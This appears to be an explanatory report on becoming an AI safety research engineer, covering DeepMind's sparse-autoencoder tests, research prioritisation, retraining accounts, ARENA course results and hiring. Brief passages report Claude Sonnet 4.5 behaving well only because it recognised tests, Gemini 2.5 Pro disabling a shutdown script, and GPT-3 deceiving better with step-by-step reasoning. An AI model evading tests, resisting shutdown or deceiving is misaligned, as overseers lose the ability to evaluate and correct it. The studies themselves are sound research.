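| Sources | One harmful set and one harmless set | Other public sets and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including two kinds of role play | Two others |
| Harmless requests that quote harmful text | "How many words are in this?", "Ignore this instruction" | "Repeat this in capitals", "Find synonyms" |
| Examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for checking | 3,850 |

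The third row stops a classifier from succeeding just by looking for alarming words, since a request to count the words in a bomb recipe is harmless.

The team scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Using activations from one layer of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, the linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single latent couldn't fit the training examples. A classifier using about 20 latents could, and it did well on familiar data it hadn't trained on, but, contrary to the team's prediction, it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar data.

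The team then checked whether the comparison was fair to the autoencoders, which had been trained on general text and not on the model's own chat replies. Further training on chats closed about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower than the original probe's on familiar data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, so the autoencoder was discarding information needed for the task.

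The autoencoders did help expose a flaw in the data. One latent was very good at separating harmful from harmless requests because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the main test. That also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on them, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such differences about as well.

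### Why the team changed its plan

Smith and colleagues say that this result alone would not have been enough. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared the two methods on 113 classification tasks and found that autoencoders rarely had an advantage, even when training examples were scarce or mislabelled. The two teams shared some members, so the evidence isn't entirely independent. Other researchers had tried using latents to steer a model's replies or remove dangerous knowledge, also with disappointing results. The successes mostly involved simple concepts or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were a big advance, finding tasks where they outperform other methods should not be so hard.

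The team stopped fundamental research on autoencoders "for the moment" and kept them as one tool among many. It said they were not useless, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

The harmful-request test was useful because either result could have affected the plan. The team had said that they would have had a reason to keep refining the latents if these had come close to matching the probe while working differently. The test probably took much less work than a year of research, since DeepMind had already trained the autoencoders and linear probes take very little compute, although Smith and colleagues don't say how long the project took.

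### An improvement that could not change the plan

The same post describes good engineering work from which the team learned much less. Some latents were active on more than 10% of tokens, and few of these had a clear meaning. The usual penalty did not prevent this because it depends only on the average frequency of activation across latents. Ten latents that are each active on 2% of tokens receive the same penalty as one that is active on 20% and nine that are never active.

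The team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. In a simplified version, a latent with frequency f costs

f + f² / 0.1

The total penalty for the ten latents at 2% is now 0.24, while the penalty for the single latent at 20% is 0.6, so training discourages very frequent latents. The change largely eliminated them and only slightly increased the error of the rebuilt activations.

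Smith and colleagues had found a defect, explained its cause and fixed it with few drawbacks, which a software engineer would recognise as good work. But they said they were unsure whether the result was an improvement. They hadn't tried the new autoencoders on a practical task, and the frequent latents might have been meaningful in a way nobody had understood. The new penalty might also have just split each frequent latent into several equally obscure ones. The team couldn't decide whether to keep working on autoencoders from a better frequency chart alone.

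Other work suggests that this is a general problem with such measures. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), larger autoencoders consistently reconstruct activations better, but their performance on practical tasks often levels off or gets worse.

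### Known and unknown concepts

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, rather than testing autoencoders themselves. He thought there had never been a strong reason to expect better generalisation. Even a perfect autoencoder, with a clear latent for every concept, might not produce a classifier that copes better with unfamiliar data. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and exclude the misleading ones. He had used this approach to remove gender from a classifier of biographies, although he acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words also worked well.

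Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that several results together had changed his mind. He would have accepted slightly worse performance, but a large gap suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concept. Smith and colleagues partly agree with Marks, writing that they are now much less sure that an ideal autoencoder should have won. This weakens the result as evidence against autoencoders, because a good one might also have lost.

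A reader of the post made the related point that the model may represent harm slightly differently from how the people who labelled the data defined it. An autoencoder that correctly found the model's representation would then score worse than a probe trained on the human labels. The reader suggested testing whether latents can predict what the model will do next, such as refusing a request. That seems a better test of whether autoencoders reveal how a model works, though a company that wants to block harmful requests would still choose the probe.

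In the most useful defence of sparse autoencoders, Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it or act on it, and that autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. For example, researchers used one to find which features of news headlines predict how many people click on them, and it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried. Errors also matter less here, because the researcher can check a suggested concept by labelling the headlines directly. An unreliable latent therefore wastes some time but doesn't invalidate the conclusion.

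By December 2025 the DeepMind team largely agreed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda calls autoencoders "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations but says they do worse than simple methods when the concept is known. One of his examples is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed never to misbehave in safety tests because it could tell it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this subtraction.

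The question is still open in 2026. Peng and colleagues note a growing number of positive results on known concepts too, and it isn't clear that autoencoders are better at finding unknown concepts than methods that take less compute. Researchers are also still examining how to measure autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares them with random baselines, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) questions the benchmarks.

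### Starting with the step most likely to fail

Part of this judgement can be written as a rule. Jacob Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018) advises researchers to start with the task that has the highest chance of making the project fail per unit of time spent on it.

Suppose a project has two steps, which the engineer can do in either order, and is worthless unless both succeed. Step A, building a page for browsing latents, takes 3 days and succeeds 90% of the time. Step B, finding latents that reliably detect harmful requests, takes 7 days and succeeds 40% of the time. If the first step fails, she can skip the other, so the expected times are

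A first: 3 + 0.9 × 7 = 9.3 days

B first: 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 8.2 days

Step A has a 10% chance of failure spread over 3 days, or 3.3% per day. Step B has a 60% chance over 7 days, or 8.6% per day, so it should come first. Many people would start with A because it is easier and gives them something to show. Steinhardt used to work that way and often had to throw away the easy parts when the hard part failed.

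This calculation assumes that a failure shows up only at the end of a step. Steinhardt also gives a version in which it can show up at any moment, and the two versions sometimes give different orders. For a half-hour task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance, the first version puts the short task first and the second puts the long one first. But under the first version, starting with the long task adds only six minutes on average.

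A cheap trial can save more time than a better order. Suppose a one-day trial of step B would expose two thirds of its failures. The engineer then has a 60% chance of going on to the full step B and still a 40% chance of reaching step A:

1 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.4 days

Steinhardt calls this de-risking, and recommends doing it for every part of a project before building any of them. If one part is hard to build, the engineer can first test the system with a stand-in, such as one that looks up the right answers. If the system still performs badly, there is no point in building the real part.

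### When the rule fails

The probabilities are guesses, as Steinhardt admits. In this example they can be quite wrong without changing the answer, since B should come first unless its chance of success is above about 77%. In closer cases the calculation adds little to common sense.

Steps also depend on each other. However risky training a model is, it has to wait for a dataset, though a few thousand examples may be enough for a trial. The rule also doesn't cover tools that speed up every later experiment, which may be worth building early even if they are certain to work.

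An engineer whose step B fails has usually tried only one of many possible versions of an idea, so the failure may not end the project as it does in the example. Steinhardt therefore tries to find out why something failed and whether other versions would fail for the same reason. DeepMind's evidence is weakest here, because Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for their result but can't say which is right. Some of those reasons would apply only to their particular autoencoders, and others to any autoencoder.

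The rule is least useful when nobody knows what the steps are. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a project, supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, and only then chose measurable tasks. The DeepMind team thinks the project might have gone nowhere if Lindsey's team had insisted on a measurable task from the start. It still advises most people to limit their exploration time, and aims for two weeks itself, because it considers Lindsey's team unusual in having excellent taste and early access to new models. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have justified the most important breakthroughs in advance, citing Newton and Darwin. This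 is a fair objection to demanding a practical payoff from all research, but a newcomer's first project is unlikely to be one of those breakthroughs.

### What product work teaches

Software engineers get little practice at this kind of decision. In most product teams, customers or managers set the requirements, and an engineer succeeds by building what they asked for. The new frequency penalty was a success by that standard. But in research, an engineer can finish everything she planned and still get a result that is of no use to anyone.

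In product work, doing steps in a bad order also rarely wastes much time, because most steps succeed. If step A had a 99% chance of success and step B 95%, starting with the wrong one would add about 0.08 days, or 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. An engineer can work from easiest to hardest for years without noticing any harm.

Some engineering habits do carry over. Many engineers build a rough prototype before committing to a design, and replace unfinished parts with stand-ins that return fixed answers, much like Steinhardt's cheating versions. They also know how to cut a project down to what is needed by Friday. Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) recommends the same thing for experiments. An engineer with an idea about a model's behaviour should first send 10 to 100 messages in a chat window, then add examples to the prompt, and only later train anything, leaving reinforcement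 learning until last. Perez also suggests cutting a large test set to 1,000 or even 300 questions, and keeping most runs under 16 hours so that each day begins with a result. (Three hundred questions may be enough to reject a bad idea, but they leave a standard error of nearly 3 points for a score near 50%.)

DeepMind's study of shutdown shows how much simple methods can accomplish. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The team first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation. An engineer who enjoys building things might have found it hard to stop without trying a more sophisticated method.

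### Whether taste can be taught

Nanda thinks that people mostly learn research taste, but slowly, because they get so little feedback. An engineer whose experiments take a day can see more than 200 results a year. If she chooses a new project every six months, she sees the outcome of two choices a year, and luck affects both. She will therefore probably learn to choose experiments much sooner than projects. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) also starts from the premise that taste is hard to work on directly.

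Nanda's remedy is to learn more from each decision. Before asking a mentor which experiment to run, the engineer should predict the answer and the reasons for it and, if she was wrong, find out why. She should also write down what she expects from each project and compare it with what happened. Smith and colleagues' mistaken prediction was useful in this way because it led them to question why they had expected a few latents to work better.

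Perez is more optimistic about most of the skills he looks for, and thinks that most people can become good at them with 6 to 18 months of practice. In his rough weighting for collaborators, getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70% and setting the project's direction for 20%, with more weight on execution for beginners. This should encourage software engineers, though the 70% includes designing the smallest experiment that would test an idea, which already takes some taste. (How highly employers rank taste comes up with what safety organisations ask of engineers.)

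In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez describes spending about a day on a first experiment, writing up the results and asking colleagues whether to continue. He warns that following whatever looks promising works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good general direction. He also says some questions need thought instead of experiments. For example, a colleague on one of his projects spent a week working out which dangerous behaviour would be most worth demonstrating.

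MAIA, a student AI safety group at MIT, teaches parts of this in a course that covers choosing experiments for the information they provide and assigns Steinhardt's essay. But there is little evidence that such teaching works. Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year, then finished a project every four months after adopting his approach, though he says other changes helped too. Nanda and Perez describe what they have seen in themselves and in the people they supervise, who had already passed a selection process.

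The procedures are probably easier to teach than the intuition. An engineer who can't yet tell which ideas are promising can still compare a method with a simple alternative, set a two-week limit and ask what result would change the plan. Experienced researchers need these procedures too. Nanda says he didn't learn much from his team's work on autoencoders in the first half of 2024, and that this changed when they began testing what the method could do.

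## Retraining for safety research: two engineers' accounts and the ARENA course

Unlike the people Nanda and Perez supervise, most software engineers who want to do safety research have no mentor, and they have to pay for months of study themselves or persuade someone else to. Two engineers who tried have written about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, and both write more about their mistakes than their successes.

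### A plan for six months

One was a developer with several years of senior experience who decided in 2022 to become a safety research engineer. The developer planned to study for about six months and join an AI laboratory that same year. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety work, gave some support, and a machine learning safety bootcamp paid a stipend, but these didn't provide a steady income. War broke out between Russia and Ukraine that February, and in the summer the developer emigrated while still trying to study.

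The developer also blames the study plan, because far too much of the time went on theory, mainly reading an introductory course on AI safety and taking notes. The developer recommends a split of 60% theory to 40% practice instead of 90 to 10. Reading was also slow because the developer's English wasn't good enough for so much text. A 10,000-word paper takes 40 minutes at 250 words a minute but 100 minutes at 100 words a minute, which adds 30 hours over thirty papers. Native speakers rarely mention this obstacle in their accounts.

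In 2023 the developer spent 453 hours on a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme where teams research a safety question. The project dragged on for 10 to 12 months and produced a conference workshop paper. Looking back, the developer would have published whatever the team had when the camp ended, because the extra months didn't improve the results.

The developer got a better result with much less effort by applying for bounties from UK AISI. Each of the two applications took a few hours, and the institute accepted both projects. The developer built the evaluation for one in about three weeks and earned the bounty, while the institute postponed the other. The developer values this result above taking part in ARENA or in MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

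The developer then advises choosing projects of one or two months that a senior researcher has approved. This is sensible, but one bounty is weak evidence for it. By the developer's account, a few people in the field win almost all the rewards, so a single win may depend a lot on luck. The account runs into 2024 and doesn't mention a job at a laboratory.

### A grant and a detour through mathematics

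Jay Bailey had a computer science degree that included little mathematics and three and a half years' experience as a software engineer, including a year and a half at Amazon. His machine learning experience was half of an online course. In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, he says he asked the Long-Term Future Fund for 50%, 75% or 100% of what he earned as a contractor. It gave him 75%, plus money for tutors and computing. He planned 25 hours of concentrated study a week and managed about 20.

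In five months he reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms, built a transformer (the kind of network behind modern language models) from scratch, and worked through about three quarters of a machine learning bootcamp's exercises. He also finished a first course in linear algebra and studied some basic probability and calculus, though he says he learned the calculus poorly. He had expected to need the whole linear algebra course before using PyTorch, and says this was "very far from true". Staff at the laboratories he hoped to join reviewed his plan early on, which helped him drop prerequisites he didn't need. He had also left part of the plan open, so he could switch from reinforcement learning to transformers when he saw where the field was going. He thinks he wouldn't have got into MATS without that switch.

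MATS went less well, as Bailey explains in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. The projects weren't ready when the fellows arrived. While they waited, he and another fellow tested whether GPT-3 became better at deceiving when it reasoned step by step. They found that it did and wrote up the result within a day or two. Their mentor asked them not to publish it, in case it helped people build more capable models. Bailey spent some of his remaining time trying to improve his mathematics, which he later called counterproductive. Many people around him wanted to solve the whole alignment problem, and he had half accepted that he should too. He concluded that he would never catch up with people who had mathematics degrees and had competed in international olympiads, and that he should have built on his engineering skills.

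He mainly regrets the mathematics he studied for a kind of theoretical work that he then gave up. The linear algebra was useful when he moved to interpretability, though the textbook he chose was more rigorous than he needed.

Interpretability didn't suit Bailey either. In a two-week trial project for a second MATS place, his teammate did most of the work in the first week, and after they stopped working together, Bailey gave up within days. By then he had accepted six months of funding for another interpretability project, with the researcher Joseph Bloom. They made it work by having Bailey do the engineering tasks Bloom kept putting off.

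Bailey explains why with rough numbers. Suppose Bloom can do five times as much research in a day as Bailey, and twice as much engineering. An engineering job that takes Bloom one day then takes Bailey two. The project loses the equivalent of five days of Bailey's research if Bloom does the job, but only two if Bailey does it, so Bailey should do the engineering even though Bloom is better at it.

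About seventeen months after the grant began, the UK government's AI task force, which became UK AISI, hired Bailey to work on evaluations. He writes in a comment under his post that he can "meaningfully contribute immediately" in evaluations, whereas other people would do interpretability work better and faster than he would. MATS's page *Jay Bailey* now lists him at Arcadia Impact, after his time at the institute.

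Both engineers succeeded most clearly in evaluations, the research closest to what they already knew. Both also had outside funding and kept going for well over a year. Someone without either advantage would probably have stopped earlier and might never have written a post about it.

### What participants build at ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London that is meant to shorten this period. It shares an office with other safety programmes. After a morning lecture, participants write code in pairs, and teaching assistants help anyone who is stuck. The gaps in the right-hand column are those that appeared in the earlier cases.

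| Week | What participants build or practise | Gap it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamentals (optional) | Networks in PyTorch, backward passes, optimisers | Working with tensors and gradients |
| Transformers and interpretability | A small transformer, linear probes, sparse autoencoders | Knowing what the numbers inside a model should look like |
| Reinforcement learning | Agents that learn games, then training a language model on human feedback | Programs that run without errors but don't learn |
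| Evaluations | Sets of test questions, and agents tested with Inspect | Turning a worry about a model into a measurement |
| Final project | A small piece of research | Choosing a question and finishing on time |

ARENA's topic outline does not list numerical precision or training across many GPUs, so an engineer could finish the course without encountering a fault like BLOOM's clipping fault.

Pair programming seems to suit people whose gaps are uneven. An iOS engineer who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as deco attended ARBOx, a shorter course in Oxford, after a year of work on image classification. Deco was still often the weaker partner because of gaps in PyTorch, linear algebra and tensor operations, and years of experience with unit tests and design patterns suddenly felt irrelevant. Deco learned much more from a patient partner's explanations than from struggling alone. Deco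 then spent about four weeks working slowly through ARENA's fundamentals, and also realised that building tools for researchers was more appealing than writing papers.

### The 2026 courses

ARENA ran the course twice in 2026. The second, ARENA 8.0, drew 571 applications. The organisers report 30 offers in one place and 35 in another. The higher figure fits better, since 27 people started and eight others with offers couldn't come. One participant left partway through, so 26 finished, fewer than 5% of applicants.

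On average, these 26 raised their rating of their PyTorch skill from 4.3 to 7.0 out of 10. Their confidence that they could build an agent using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, rose from 2.9 to 7.6. By the end, they rated their general reinforcement learning skill at only 6.0. They apparently felt more confident about rebuilding what they had just built than about using reinforcement learning elsewhere.

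ARENA 8.0 is a poor guide to how well software engineers do on the course, because only one participant was working as a software engineer when it began, and only four had more than a year of professional experience. Twelve had doctorates or were studying for them. The three previous courses had somewhat more engineers. In the table, DQN is another reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns how much reward each action is likely to bring.

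| | ARENA 5.0 | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | Apr–May 2025 | Sep–Oct 2025 | Jan–Feb 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| Over a year as a software engineer | 5 of 28 | 6 of 27 | 7 of 29 | 4 of 26 |
| PyTorch skill | 5.0 to 7.4 | 5.1 to 7.1 | 4.9 to 7.4 | 4.3 to 7.0 |
| Confidence in building a DQN agent | 4.0 to 8.2 | 4.2 to 7.6 | 6.1 to 9.3 | 3.3 to 7.9 |
| Confidence in designing an evaluation | 4.2 to 9.0 | 5.2 to 8.7 | 6.4 to 9.3 | 5.0 to 8.1 |
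| Guessed time to learn it alone | 9.3 weeks | 10.8 weeks | 9.4 weeks | 9.6 weeks |

The ratings rose by similar amounts each time. But even in ARENA 7.0, only about a quarter of participants had much engineering experience, and ARENA publishes averages for the whole group, so outsiders can't tell whether the engineers gained more or less than the rest.

The last row covers the four taught weeks but not the final project. ARENA 8.0 participants guessed that learning the material on their own would take 2.6 weeks for the fundamentals, 2.4 for transformers and interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations, a total of 9.6 weeks. In all four courses, evaluations had the lowest or joint lowest figure. This fits the two forum accounts, but participants also found that week's exercises less polished, so they may have learned less from it.

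One participant in ARENA 8.0 said the course's main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. Bailey had a salary and tutors but still fell short of the hours he had planned. Chaudhury, Guo and Chilana (2022), in *There's no way to keep up!*, interviewed 22 people teaching themselves machine learning and concluded that such learners need better ways to monitor their progress.

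### What the ratings can't show

Everything in that table is self-assessed, and a beginner may not know enough to rate herself accurately. Suppose she gives herself 5 on the first day, realises during the course that 3 would have been right, and gives herself 7 at the end. The table would show a gain of 2 when she had really gained 4. Some participants in ARENA 6.0 raised this problem, and the organisers then began asking people how accurate their first ratings had been. In ARENA 7.0 about equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. In ARENA 8.0 most said about right, a sizeable minority said too low and two said too high. The final ratings can also be too high, which would overstate the gain, because people fill in the survey on the last day of five weeks they have mostly enjoyed, before they have had time to forget anything.

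There is no comparison group either. Applicants who pass a coding test and an interview would probably have learned a good deal in those five weeks anyway. Across the four courses, 26 people with offers didn't take up their places. They would make a reasonable comparison group, although their reasons for not attending might affect the results. ARENA could learn more by giving both groups the same test, such as two hours to find a bug planted in model-training code, than by asking people how confident they feel.

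There is little evidence so far that ARENA gets participants hired, though it may well help them do safety jobs better. Six participants in ARENA 8.0 had full-time safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had those offers before the course began. Six more were in the middle of applications, two of which had come about through the course. Most of the eight offers that participants held at the end of ARENA 5.0 also predated the course.

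ARENA doesn't measure experimental judgement. Its closest question is about participants' confidence in designing an evaluation, but someone can be confident and still leave out an essential control. Some participants wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. They also found that the evaluation exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on track. Better exercises might help, but research rarely provides that kind of feedback, so some of the discomfort may be good preparation.

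### What beginners worry about

ARENA's participants had at least begun to learn machine learning when they applied. Cai and Guo surveyed people at an earlier stage over two months in the summer of 2018 and received 645 responses. While 42% blamed weak mathematics or concepts, only 4%, or about nine people, reported difficulty training and testing a model, which is what held up Brockman and Rahtz.

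People already doing the work report different difficulties. *Understanding Open Source Contributor Profiles in Popular Machine Learning Libraries* (2024) summarises two earlier studies of such people. In one, 11 professionals at a company mainly struggled to create a repeatable workflow. In the other, 278 practitioners cited low accuracy, uncertainty about how the system would behave, and having no way to know the correct output.

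Beginners probably name mathematics because it is the most visible obstacle. Tutorials put equations on the first page, while people notice silent errors only after they have trained a model and started to doubt the result. Cai and Guo were surprised that so many respondents considered theory their main limitation, since even experts rely heavily on trial and error and rules of thumb. The respondents did lack mathematics, but learning it first might not have helped them much.

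### Replicating a paper

The usual alternative is to learn by replicating existing work. *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019) reports advice from Carey, a researcher who coached people making this move. Carey suggested spending a month trying to replicate a paper from a safety workshop, and said that beginners normally need one to six weeks of full-time work. He advised anyone who needs much longer to build other skills first. For people who aren't yet getting internships or jobs, he thought six months of publishing replications was much more often the right choice than six months of studying mathematics.

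Daniel Ziegler's move to OpenAI's safety team is a best-case example of this retraining. According to 80,000 Hours, Ziegler was a strong software engineer who knew only basic machine learning when he and a housemate spent about six full-time weeks on reinforcement learning in early 2018. They read 20 to 30 papers, at roughly two hours each including discussion, and spent 2 to 10 days on each algorithm they implemented. They tried every algorithm on very easy tasks first. When one partly worked, they looked for remaining bugs before adjusting any settings. For PPO, they also compared their code with OpenAI's published version, including how it rescaled observations, until theirs performed almost as well.

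That published version gave them a known result to aim for, which makes replication good practice for debugging. Rahtz found that replication did less to develop research taste. Ziegler also had direct advice from the leader of the team he wanted to join, which few applicants get.

Rahtz's eight months don't fit Carey's timetable. The times aren't directly comparable, because Rahtz was rebuilding a system with two training loops from scratch as a side project, but someone applying Carey's rule strictly might have told a future DeepMind researcher to go away and practise. How long a rebuild takes depends as much on the paper as on the person. Ziegler added to Carey's advice by suggesting that beginners rebuild several papers roughly, without trying to match their results, as well as one in full. This protects them from spending most of a year on an unlucky choice of paper.

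80,000 Hours estimated in 2018 that learning to implement and debug these algorithms takes at least 200 hours. That is five full-time weeks, or ten at Bailey's pace. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises allowing about a year, including the job search. The developer who planned on six months had allowed enough time only for the studying.

### How much mathematics

The answer depends on the work, and the earlier cases give a fair idea of what each kind uses.

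| Work | Mathematics | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running evaluations | Proportions, standard errors, paired comparisons | Deciding whether a 4-point lead is noise |
| Training and debugging | Gradients, logarithms, tensor shapes | Checking that the first loss is near ln C |
| Reinforcement learning | The same, plus averages over random outcomes | Correcting for two programs' different probabilities |
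| Interpretability | Linear algebra | Subtracting a direction from a model's activations |
| Theory | Proofs, often at postgraduate level | Work at the Alignment Research Center |

For training and debugging, the central idea is the chain rule, which finds the effect of an early weight by multiplying the effects of the steps after it. Take a network with one input x = 1 and two weights in a row, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. Its output is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. If the correct answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the gradients are

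for w₁: 2 × (6 − 5) × w₂ × x = 2 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 6

for w₂: 2 × (6 − 5) × w₁ × x = 2 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 4

PyTorch does this automatically, so an engineer never needs to do it by hand at work. But the first line shows that if w₂ is 0, the gradient for w₁ is also 0, so w₁ doesn't change at that step even though nothing is wrong with it. An engineer who understands this will look at the later layers when an early one isn't learning.

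Interpretability needs more linear algebra, though much of it is of this kind. Suppose a model's activations are (2, 1), and researchers have found a direction, (0.6, 0.8), that seems to represent "this is a test". To measure how much of that direction is present, they multiply matching entries and add:

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

They then subtract that amount of the direction:

(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

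Measuring again gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so no component along the direction remains. The calculation is the same for real activations, which have thousands of entries.

Many software engineers have already studied some of the mathematics used in machine learning. Kahani and Jaskolka (2026), in *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers*, compared a list of machine learning topics with the required courses at five universities. The courses generally covered basic probability, vectors, matrices and introductory calculus, but often left out maximum likelihood, matrix decompositions and the more advanced optimisers. The sample is small, and some of the missing topics are easier to pick up in passing than their names suggest. For instance, maximum likelihood means choosing the weights that make the correct answers as probable as possible, which is what a program does when it minimises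 the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to each correct answer.

*How to be an AI safety research engineer* calls linear algebra essential and recommends some grounding in probability and calculus. That seems about right for most research engineering, and Bailey's experience suggests learning it alongside PyTorch instead of beforehand. Ziegler, though, later wished for slightly more time on the fundamentals, and deco had to go back to them.

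Statistics probably deserves more time than this advice gives it. An engineer who can't derive a gradient can usually have a library compute it, but she has to recognize for herself when three training runs are too few to support her claim. Someone who plans to work on evaluations and has a month for mathematics would do better to study standard errors and experimental design than to take a second course in linear algebra.

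Theoretical work is different because mathematics is the job itself. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit to an organisation with a reputation for unusually abstract research. An engineer without a strong mathematical background should expect to need years of study for this kind of work, not just a few evenings a week.

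## What safety organisations ask of engineers, and what AI agents now do

The skills an engineer needs to learn also depend on which skills employers are short of, and those have changed since 2021. That year Andy Jones, whose probe environments could have helped Rahtz, published an appeal for software engineers while working at Anthropic. He wrote that the big safety laboratories wanted to interview right away anyone who could write a substantial pull request for a major machine learning library. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which the maintainers review before accepting.

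### The appeal of 2021

Jones's argument began with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before. Until then, safety researchers were mostly limited to predicting what might go wrong with advanced AI. Now they could run experiments on a real system, but this took hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom software. Few people in the field had handled projects of that size. Jones said several other safety organisations had told him the same.

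According to Jones, every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining, and the only other firm requirement was being easy to get on with. Anthropic drew no hard line between researchers and engineers. Jones thought many engineers still imagined that researchers wrote rough prototypes and left others to clean them up. To avoid that job, they applied for research positions, where employers judged them on their weakest skills.

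A pull request is a good test of some abilities. To change how PyTorch computes a loss, an engineer has to find the right few files among thousands, work out why the code is as it is, and satisfy reviewers who have no obligation to accept her change. A pull request is a weaker test of whether she would notice that an experiment lacks a control. It is also weaker evidence of skill than it was in 2021, because an agent can now write the change and a reviewer can't easily tell how much of it the engineer understood.

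Many of the people who replied to Jones couldn't take up the offer. One asked how an average engineer with five years' experience could become the kind he wanted, since the career guide he recommended seemed to be for people with none. Jones had planned a companion post on this but found it much harder to write than he expected. A self-taught web programmer who had spent four years looking for a way in complained that the field kept calling AI risk an emergency while accepting only exceptional programmers who could move to the San Francisco area. Anthropic had just rejected another reader, and its requirement to work in person ruled out a parent who could work only part-time from home.

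A commenter also objected to the second half of Jones's test, which was to have a considered view about AI and the future. The commenter thought this would favour people who speak impressively, and that publishing the question invited rehearsed answers. Jones replied that the question was only for engineers to ask themselves.

The complaints are compatible with a real shortage. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had just received about 500 applications for 30 places on a machine learning bootcamp, so many people were willing to try. Employers were short of people who could already do the work and had little capacity to train the others.

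### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

In early 2024 MATS, the fellowship that Bailey attended, interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others about whom the field needed. It sorted people into three types:

- **Iterators** run experiments quickly, learn from the results and run the next ones.
- **Connectors** develop new ideas about what could go wrong or how to prevent it, and link them to experiments.
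- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

| Who was hiring or funding | First choice | Second choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

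Many interviewees said they wanted roughly fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. This was good news for software engineers, since most who move into research engineering would be Iterators. MATS thought Iterators were relatively easy to identify and train, though people from outside the field could need six months or more of preparation. The largest companies also required very strong software skills, because many developers would struggle to navigate codebases as large as theirs.

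A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that research engineers mattered more than the study suggested, and that the team's paper with the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent would have been impossible without them. But the same person said the team's most important vacancy was for managers.

Another reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small organisations form around one person's idea and then hire people to pursue it, so they will report little need for a second person with ideas, even if the field badly needs more of them. The table therefore shows which jobs existed in 2024, but is less useful for judging what research was missing.

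### The shortage of supervisors

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was now a major bottleneck at technical organisations, even those with money to hire.

If a senior researcher has ten hours a week for supervision, she can take on two newcomers who each need five hours, or ten experienced people who each need one. An organisation with money for ten hires and one such supervisor will look for people who need almost no help. The interviewees described this kind of hiring, although some larger organisations had supervisors to spare and couldn't get approval for more staff.

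A hiring mistake also wastes supervisors' time, so employers rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on a reference from a researcher whose judgement they know. They give this more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. People who study alone are therefore at a disadvantage, however good their work is, because nobody in the field has seen it.

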